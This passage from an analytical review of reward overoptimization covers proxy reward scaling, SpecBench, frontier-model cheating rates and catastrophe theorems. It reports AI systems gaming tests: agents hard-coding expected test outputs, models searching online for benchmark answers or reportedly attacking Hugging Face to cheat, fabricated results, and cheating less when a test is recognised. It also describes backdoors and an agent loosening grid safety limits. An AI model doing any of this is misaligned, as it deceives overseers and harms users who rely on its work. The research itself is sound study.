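| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

Both log D and √(log D) fit much better than √D and D, which had R² values of 0.803 and 0.571 in the first setting. The gain therefore clearly grows very slowly with data. For the smallest proxy, log D fits slightly better than √(log D) in both noisy settings, but a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two forms in any of the four settings. The test did favour √(log D) for the larger proxies with exact labels. The R² range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract holds only for exact labels.

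The two forms are hard to tell apart because √(log D) is almost a straight line in log D over this range. If the curves match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. They separate only at much larger D. Going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would add 85% of that rise under the square root and 111% under the plain logarithm.

The theory supports the square root, but the experiment doesn't closely match its assumptions. None of the answers to the 128 new prompts had appeared in any comparison, so by the reasoning in the second half of the proof, no policy could have gained anything. The policies did gain, because reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that p represents this generalization only in a stylized way. The gold scores also weren't quite normal, and had longer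 tails on the low side for the four prompts they examined. The law is best regarded as a good summary of these curves, and the theory suggests why it has this shape.

### What tenfold data buys

If the gain is proportional to √(log D), ten times as many comparisons multiply it by √(1 + 2.3/log D).

| Comparisons | √(log D) | Extra gain from ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | 17% |
| 6,000 | 2.95 | 12% |
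| 60,000 | 3.32 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 9% |
| 3,000,000 | 3.86 | 7% |

Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log D, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The percentages would be somewhat higher if each comparison were relevant to only a few prompts, because D would then be multiplied by a small p.

Collecting ten times as much data also raises the useful amount of KL by log 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, that means drawing about ten times as many samples. A developer who finds that quality peaks at 500 samples per answer might therefore try about 5,000 after collecting ten times the data. This estimate uses the theorem's upper limit. The all-pairs construction supports only half as many extra nats, or about three times the original number of samples.

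In the experiment, every tenfold increase in data came from using ten times as many prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Collecting ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts could well help less.

### The gold model is also a proxy

The gold model's score counts as the goal only by definition. The model learned from a limited set of human choices and makes mistakes of its own. In the riddle example, it rated the sentence about potholes above the correct answer, "A sponge".

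Write S for the gold score and suppose that S = G + gold error, where G is now what people actually want. The experiment measures

M − S = proxy error − gold error.

Comparing the proxy's scores with the gold model's hides any error they share. If both overrate confident false answers by 2 points, the experiment shows no error on those answers, however often the policy produces them. Shared errors are likely, because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and often starts from a similar language model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) warns that experiments may understate reward hacking when both reward models are built on language models trained on the same text. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about proxies tuned from one base model, because averaging their scores does not remove the mistakes they share.

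The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Heavy optimization produces outputs unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so a falling gold score may partly reflect the gold model's errors in scoring them.

Stiennon and colleagues' experiments with summaries used human raters, and they show that the rise and fall isn't an artefact of gold models. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human and artificial raters on the same task. They trained reward models on choices from three sources: paid human raters, a varied pool of 13 simulated raters with 25% of their choices flipped, and a single GPT-4 prompt. With the human raters and the noisy pool, quality rose and then fell as optimization increased. With the single GPT-4 rater, quality never fell, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did (65% against 66%).

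Dubois and colleagues suspect that consistency explains the difference. Individual human choices differed from the majority of three about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4, and inconsistent choices produce a worse reward model. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 rater would have concluded that best-of-1024 was much better than reinforcement learning. With human feedback, best-of-1024 was worse. People preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51% of the time, compared with 55% for reinforcement learning.

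Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent, and so was Aouad and colleagues' when it gave exact labels. Overoptimization still occurred in those experiments, so it doesn't require noise, but noise from real raters would probably make the peak occur earlier.

A gold model can also affect which method seems best. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of story pairs. Some of the smaller proxy judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But in seven of eight settings, the verdict-only judges produced policies that the gold judge ranked higher at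 their peak.

The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have shared those judges' preferences. Raychev and colleagues also used a different, much larger judge, which preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to the 40 expected by chance. This judge was also from the same family, and no people rated the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. A person who read a few of them would quickly notice the repetition, but a judge that sees one pair at a time has little basis for penalizing it.

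People's ratings are also a proxy for what they want, so replacing the gold model with people would still leave the difference between the two unmeasured. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved of this behavior, so even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have rewarded it.

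## Whether error grows with capability and task size

Most of those curves come from optimizing one model progressively harder against one measure, so they don't show whether a more capable model or a larger task produces more error under the same optimization pressure. "Error grows with scale" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | What varies | What stays fixed | Supporting result |
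|---|---|---|---|
| More search finds larger errors that already exist | Number of candidates | Model, task and measure | The winner's average error rises with the number of candidates |
| Training moves the policy to places where the measure is worse | Amount of training | Starting model, task and measure | The trained policy's outputs have a larger average error even without selection among them |
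| More capable systems find exploits that weaker ones miss | Capability | Task, measure, search and access to tools | The stronger system has a larger error |
| Larger tasks are harder to check | Task size | Model, search and effort spent on checking | Error rises with task size |

In all four cases, a researcher who wants to show harm must also find that G falls.

The normal model and the best-of-n experiments support the claim about search. For training, one comparison comes from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives language models tools and counts how often they exploit the scoring. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, calls this suggestive evidence from one model family. Reinforcement learning also made the model better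 at reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a changed policy from the effect of greater capability.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers taught OpenAI's model o3 what its users wanted and what its grader would reward, then made the two conflict. o3 increasingly favoured what the grader would reward as its training progressed.

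### Early results on capability

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of differing ability on the flawed, hand-written measures mentioned earlier. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Sometimes true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. This is the clearest early evidence that greater capability can lower G as well as raise the error.

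Two later results seem to disagree. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect on overoptimization, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, one five times the size of the other, and both could only write answers for a reward model to score. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implied score came from the policy itself, so a larger policy also meant a larger proxy. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies withstood more optimization, which could fully explain why the larger model overoptimized less.

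### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that it can run any number of times. Each visible test checks one feature, while a set of hidden tests checks the same features in combination.

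For a database, visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables and group results. A held-out test might use one query that does all three. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets, so full marks are possible. Zhao and colleagues define

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

With the visible pass rate as M and the held-out pass rate as a stand-in for G, the gap is the measurement error.

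Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied much more. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest model had a gap. This is evidence against a general rule that error grows with capability, but we can learn little from it about exploits. If M, the visible score, is close to 100% for every model, the gap is almost exactly the share of held-out tests that the model fails. Finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is then nearly the same as finding that they write better programs.

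Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately, and the features failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately hacking, but their "reward hacking gap" still includes the full 65-point difference.

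#### Task size

The gap's 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rises by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The total rise over the whole range of tasks is about 50 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out test. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so size is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run.

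This supports the claim that larger tasks are harder to check, but only when the amount of checking doesn't grow with the task, because the number of visible tests hardly changes with task size.

| Task size | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| Medium | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| Long | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

The trend could therefore reflect less thorough testing as much as task length. Programming language also varies with length, since seven of the nine short tasks are in Python and none of the long ones are.

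More tests didn't reliably help, however. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on a compiler task. It barely changed on several others. A better measure can show where an agent's work is faulty, but that helps only if the agent is able to correct the faults.

#### Search

Each agent worked inside an outer program that repeatedly prompted it for new versions. In tree search, one such method, the outer program picks the version with the best visible score and prompts the agent to improve it. On the compiler task, an agent using tree search wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, the agent produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and looked them up. This program passed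 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the outer program selected it. The error rose from 10 points to 97, while G fell from 43% to zero.

Across all runs, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for OpenAI's agent Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code it grew in the later stages. The worst gaps often grew too.

In an earlier study, included as an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the real goal was faster training of a complete model. The proportion of tasks with a visible gain but no real one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of that rise may follow from the definition, because a task can count toward this proportion only once its visible score has improved.

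#### A compiler built under supervision

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 points for agents working alone on this task. Nearly all of the supervised compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs it should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a standard collection of over 900 test programs, all valid, so no test had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

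The comparison makes the supervised compiler look better than it is, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from that same standard collection. Some agents working alone had a gap of zero because their compilers didn't work at all, so the gap should be reported with a second number.

### The cost of correcting larger models

Developers may care less about how often a fault occurs than about how much work it takes to remove. Canale measures this as a *burden*, the training needed to bring a fault below a fixed rate, and assumes that it follows a power law:

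burden = a × N^α,

where N is the model's size. If the budget for corrections grows in proportion to N, an exponent α below 1 means that correction takes a shrinking share of the budget, and an exponent above 1 means that it takes a growing share. Canale preregistered the studies, publishing the analysis and the decision rule before seeing any results. Under that rule, scaling "helps" only if the whole confidence interval for α lies below 0.9. If the interval crosses 0.9 or 1.1, the result is undetermined.

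The main study corrected four faults in Qwen2.5, a family of open models. It corrected three of them in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The fourth was a planted *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, and the study corrected it in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Burden here means computing power.

| Fault | Exponent α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
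| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

An exponent of 0.48 means a model ten times as large needs about three times as much computing power to correct. It needs about 30% as many training examples, but each example takes ten times as much computing power to process. When the trainer knew the backdoor's trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When the trainer didn't know it, 4,096 examples failed to remove the behaviour in four of the five models, so there was too little data to estimate an exponent.

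The undetermined results leave open whether size has an effect. For agreement with the user, the data are consistent with anything from a clear advantage for large models to a clear disadvantage. Two more runs at the largest size narrowed the interval to between 0.52 and 1.15, which is still inconclusive. Before correction, agreement with the user rose with model size from 61% to 96%. A fault can therefore become more common with size without a matching rise in the effort needed to correct it.

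Canale qualifies both favourable verdicts. Larger models started with fewer false answers, so they needed less improvement to reach the target. If the target is instead to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rises to 0.57 and the verdict becomes undetermined. Both verdicts held for a second model family, Qwen3, but the Qwen3 verdict on risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

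Exponents fitted to small models can also lead to underestimates for large ones. Suppose the total burden is N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5, because one fault is common but takes relatively less effort to correct as N grows, while another is rare but takes relatively more. A power law through the burdens at N = 1 and N = 10 has an exponent of 0.54 and predicts a burden of about 142 at N = 10,000, where the true burden is 10,100. Canale proves that any sum of power laws with different exponents causes this kind of underestimate. In the Qwen2.5 data, the curves for false answers and risky preferences steepened with size, and exploratory estimates of their exponents were near 1 at 72 billion parameters, though with wide intervals.

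A separate preregistered analysis used existing data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computing power needed to protect a spam filter against one kind of attack grew with an exponent of 0.60. With a weaker training method, no model reached the target, so no exponent could be estimated.

None of these studies measures reward hacking. Canale gives reward hacking a higher exponent than most other faults in a simulation, but chose that number only for illustration. The studies are useful here mainly as a warning against treating "alignment" as one quantity that improves or worsens with size.

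### Frontier models that exploit their tests

Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that exploits have become more sophisticated as models have improved. Early systems stumbled on simple ones. In a boat-racing game, for example, one system circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. A weaker system couldn't have carried out either exploit. These cases support the third claim taken literally, but they don't show that more capable models cheat more often.

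Better access to tools explains part of the change. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent that can run code has many more unintended ways to complete a task. A chatbot that only writes answers can't alter the program that grades them, however capable it is.

Exploits can badly distort estimates of what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours, about 24 times as long, if it counts as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. In documentation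 quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, but it found no clear link between capability and cheating. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

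Another evaluator, Gray Swan, found much wider differences between models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

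These rates don't carry over from one test to another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the same two Claude models on a different set of environments that tempt agents to cheat. Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), one model's rate varied sixfold depending on the instructions.

| Test | Lower rates | Higher rates |
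|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Opus 4.5: 0%; GPT-4o: 0.9% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: 13.9% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%; Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%; GPT-5.4: 14.1% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | GPT-5.6 Sol, one set of instructions: 5.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol, another set: 34.5% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% | Grok 4.7: 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
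| peralice | Claude Fable 5.2: about 10% | Claude Opus 5.5: about 30% |

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 text games with deliberate loopholes, likewise reports that a model's rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of three models on graphics programs (84%) and the lowest on algorithm design (33%), though the second figure comes from only ten problems. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore advises against pooling such rates or inferring a general effect of scale from them.

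### Why the results conflict

Capability makes a system better at the task and better at exploiting the score. Suppose a system solves a task properly with probability p. If it can't, it finds and uses an exploit with probability q. Its pass rate M is then p + (1 − p)q, its true success rate G is p, and

average error = (1 − p) × q.

Greater capability lowers the first factor and tends to raise the second. The table uses invented values of p and q for three systems on easy and hard tasks.

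| Tasks | System | p | q | M | G | Error | Exploits as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 20% | 5% | 24% | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Easy | Medium | 50% | 40% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Easy | Strong | 90% | 80% | 98% | 90% | 8% | 8% |
| Hard | Weak | 2% | 5% | 7% | 2% | 5% | 71% |
| Hard | Medium | 10% | 40% | 46% | 10% | 36% | 78% |
| Hard | Strong | 40% | 80% | 88% | 40% | 48% | 55% |

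On easy tasks, error rises with capability and then falls, because strong systems can usually succeed without an exploit. On hard tasks, it rises throughout. Researchers may see error fall if they give every model the same tasks, but rise if they use harder tasks for better models. People tend to give better systems harder work, so rising error may be more relevant to everyday use.

Some direct evidence links exploits to task difficulty. Rogero reports that models that used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks sometimes used them on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty programming tasks and found that more models attempted exploits on tasks near the limit of what they could solve. It identified those tasks by how much the scores varied between runs. Successful cheating in some runs would also make scores vary, so part of this relationship may be circular.

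The choice of statistic can also reverse a trend. On the hard tasks in the table, the error is higher for the strong system than for the medium one (48% versus 36%), but the share of passes that rely on exploits is lower (55% versus 78%). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported the second kind of figure. It audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's rates, which count cheating among all runs, and it depends on whether a solution is available to retrieve. *Coding or Cheating?* describes the reward hacking reported earlier in Claude models as resolved in recent versions, based on results for Claude Opus 4.8 on a different set of tasks.

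The factor q also mixes the ability to find an exploit with the tendency to use it, and developers can reduce that tendency through training. This may be why the trends differ by company. Rogero cites Cursor's finding that more capable models generally hack more, except for GPT models. Rogero also cites a similar finding from ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, where the exception was Claude models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hacking fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to tell every model to get the highest score by any means, then compare the exploits each one finds.

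In this simple model, G never falls as capability rises, because a system uses an exploit only after failing to solve the task properly. The outcome is worse when a system abandons honest work that was partly succeeding, as the agent on the compiler task did. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's results also fit this more serious case. Most reports on frontier models measure only how often cheating occurs, so they don't show whether greater capability lowered G.

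A more capable model may also be better at recognizing a test. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the pattern holds, measured cheating could fall from one model to the next while cheating outside tests stays the same. METR raises a related concern in discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was easy to see. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because developers who keep correcting the misbehaviour they detect may end up with models that are better at avoiding detection.

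## The argument that a fixed objective ends in catastrophe

Most known exploits have done little harm, and developers can usually repair a measure once they have seen a system exploit it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) accepts both points but argues that a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any objective fixed in advance will cause a catastrophe. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) had already named the most extreme version of this idea "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". The 2026 paper uses a less extreme definition of catastrophe and proves its result from stated assumptions.

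### The premises

1. *The objective judges outcomes.* Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. The alternative is to judge actions directly, for example by training a system to imitate what people do. Judging outcomes lets a developer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also rewards any other route to a high score. In lecture notes, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the danger with King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch also turned his food and his daughter to gold.
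2. *The proxy M contains limited information about the goal G.* The designer supplies that information before the agent learns about its environment, and M never changes afterwards.
3. *The agent can bring about many different outcomes.* It knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected M. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be within reach.
4. *Almost all arbitrary outcomes are bad.*

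If M contains little information about G, it probably contains none about the particular outcomes that turn out to be reachable. The reachable outcome with the highest M is then no better than an arbitrary one, and an arbitrary outcome is bad.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

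### Why incompetence is safe in this model

The March paper compares performance with two reference points. The first is the best average G from an *uninformed policy*, one that contains no information about the environment or the goal. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best average G a fully capable agent can get by maximizing an *uninformed objective*, such as the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. A superintelligent robot with that objective would rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest.

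A robot that picks a policy at random and a robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective are both uninformed about the goal, but the first selects among policies and the second effectively selects among outcomes. Suppose there are 10,000 possible policies. Of these, 9,000 leave the robot lying on the floor, and the other 1,000 each rearrange the house in a different way, with only 10 acceptable results. A policy picked at random is harmless about 90% of the time. The maximizer effectively picks from 1,001 outcomes, which are the 1,000 arrangements and lying on the floor. Only 11 of these are acceptable, so it does harm about 99% of the time.

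Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if average G falls below a threshold somewhere between the two reference points. They assume there is a gap between these points. This is reasonable for a robot on a floor but less so for a system that already controls a chemical plant, where random commands could be disastrous.

### The toy proof

In a simple case from the paper, every outcome is either safe (G = 1) or unsafe (G = 0). Each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and, independently, a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable. Each reachable outcome has some policy that leads to it. The designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time.

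1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to 1 billion, then draw one winning label. The outcomes with that label are the ones within reach, so each has a one-in-a-billion chance, as before.
2. The designer fixes M before the draw. The agent then finds the outcome with the highest M among those with the winning label. M therefore already determines a pick for every label, a billion picks in all.
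3. Without information about G, each pick would be safe 1% of the time. To make a pick safe half the time, M must contain at least 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits, about the outcomes with that label. This is the KL divergence between a coin that comes up "safe" half the time and one that does so 1% of the time.
4. The labels divide the outcomes into groups with unrelated values. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the requirements add up.
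5. The designer could make some picks safer than others, but the cost in bits rises ever faster as a pick becomes safer. The cheapest way to reach a given average is to treat all labels equally.

M must therefore contain at least 2.3 billion bits about G, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

The general theorem has the same form:

information in M about G ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

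Here t is the safety threshold. The reference term b is the average G from maximizing the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that an agent who knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The highest attainability of any outcome is a. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that G is unrelated to which outcomes can be reached.

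The square bracket is the *divergence factor*, which reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The *attainability factor*, 1/a, is roughly the length of the contingency plan, because an agent working down a list of safe outcomes would expect to try about 1/a of them before finding one it can attain. The attainability factor matters far more in practice. If b falls from 1% to one in a million, the divergence factor rises only from 2.3 bits to 9.0, whereas making outcomes ten times harder to attain multiplies the whole bound by ten.

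### Whether the amounts are prohibitive

The table keeps t at 0.5 and b at 0.01.

| Highest attainability | Least information | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 290 bytes | 50 words of text |
| 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes | A short novel |
| 1 in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes | A thousand short novels |
| 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | Two models with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each |
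| 1 in 10^18 | 290 petabytes | Two million such models |

Whether 0.3 gigabytes is too much depends on where it comes from. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a developer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, nearly 8,000 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment. But language models also learn from many terabytes of text, much of it about what people want. Nobody has measured how much of that text counts as information about G in the theorem's sense. The information must also end up in M. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* points out that an AI that understands human values can't necessarily be used to score outcomes, because it might lie or stay silent. The bound is only a minimum, so a measure that meets it can still be unsafe.

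Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger figure, millions or billions of terabytes. An outcome for their coding agent is a whole history of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate uses the length of an outcome's description, but the formula counts only the bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome. If 1% of outcomes are safe, about 6.6 bits are enough to identify one on a shared list, however long its description is. For the divergence factor to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be around one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe histories could be that rare among all possible strings of data, because nearly every random string is noise. But a designer could reject the noise with one short rule. The theorem excludes such a rule by treating the value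 of every string as a separate fact.

### Outcomes with unrelated values

Under the independence assumption, learning that flooding one city would be bad tells us nothing about whether flooding another would be bad. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and different groups have unrelated values. The same bound holds, except that *a* becomes the highest probability of reaching any outcome in a group. A group is usually easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound should fall.

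They reply that it may not fall at all. If actions have deterministic results, and similar outcomes are either all reachable or all unreachable, then a group of similar outcomes is no easier to reach than any one of them.

That is an extreme case. Suppose instead that a group contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being within reach. At least one is within reach 63% of the time, and the bound drops from 2.3 billion bits to 3.7 bits. Everyday goals seem closer to this second case. The dishes in a clean kitchen can be arranged in countless ways, and an agent that can't produce one arrangement can nearly always produce another.

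Since a is the *highest* attainability, a single dependable option also makes the bound tiny. For example, if an agent can almost always switch itself off and leave the world alone, the bound is only a few bits. An agent that always did this would be useless, but it would avoid catastrophe, which is what the theorem is about.

The bound of 2.3 billion bits applies only if people's preferences contain tens of billions of judgements that can't be inferred from one another. If 1% of groups are safe and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being within reach, there must be at least 69 billion groups for a safe one to be within reach half the time. With fewer groups, even an agent that maximized G itself would miss the threshold more than half the time.

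### Objectives that can change

The attainability factor arises because the designer has to commit before the draw. In the toy case, a designer who could wait until afterward would need to supply information about only one label, or 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues therefore consider continual learning of preferences a promising remedy. The designer could comment on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from the environment.

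Revising M would use evidence about G that the agent in the model ignores because its M is fixed. The agent knows exactly what would happen under every policy, including the harmless results of doing very little. Those results are evidence about G because they are much better than arbitrary outcomes. Revising M helps only if the designer gets accurate reports and the agent accepts the revision, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

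### Whether a trained model maximizes its objective

The theorem also assumes an agent that finds the best policy for M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that training never produces such an agent. The model may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm may stop short of the best solution. The resulting errors make the model depart from its objective however well the developer specified it.

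This makes the theorem less directly applicable, but it isn't reassuring in itself, because departing from M doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to G. If training produced a model that skilfully pursued some other fixed objective, the bound would apply to that objective too, since the objective could contain no more information about G than the designer supplied.

A model might instead have no objective about outcomes. The March paper's abstract applies its results to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". Its conclusion is more careful, and notes that developers usually deploy models with frozen parameters, which don't explicitly optimize such an objective. Some researchers worry that these models behave as if they did. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when frozen models are safe. Their theorem therefore describes a powerful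 planner that receives M as an instruction, and it is an open question how closely a model merely shaped by M resembles such a planner. The theorem also doesn't estimate how capable a system must be to become dangerous.

### Measures that pass an accuracy test

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a measure M can pass a strict test and still be catastrophic. They call M catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives average G to its lowest possible value, regardless of the starting distribution or optimization method.

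In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. G is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The measure M gives the crash a score of 1 but agrees with G on the other three states. Cross and colleagues prove that if G varies between states and never reaches a perfect 1, any test that allows a measure to be wrong about even one state also allows a catastrophic measure. To rule this out with 20 switches, a test would have to check more than a million states.

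If states vary continuously, a catastrophic measure can have a spike at the worst state that is narrow enough to pass any test permitting some small rate of disagreement. It is also not enough for M to rise with everything people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed the harm from omitting attributes, but Cross and colleagues' restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If M puts too much weight on meals, the best plan under M can sacrifice satisfaction completely.

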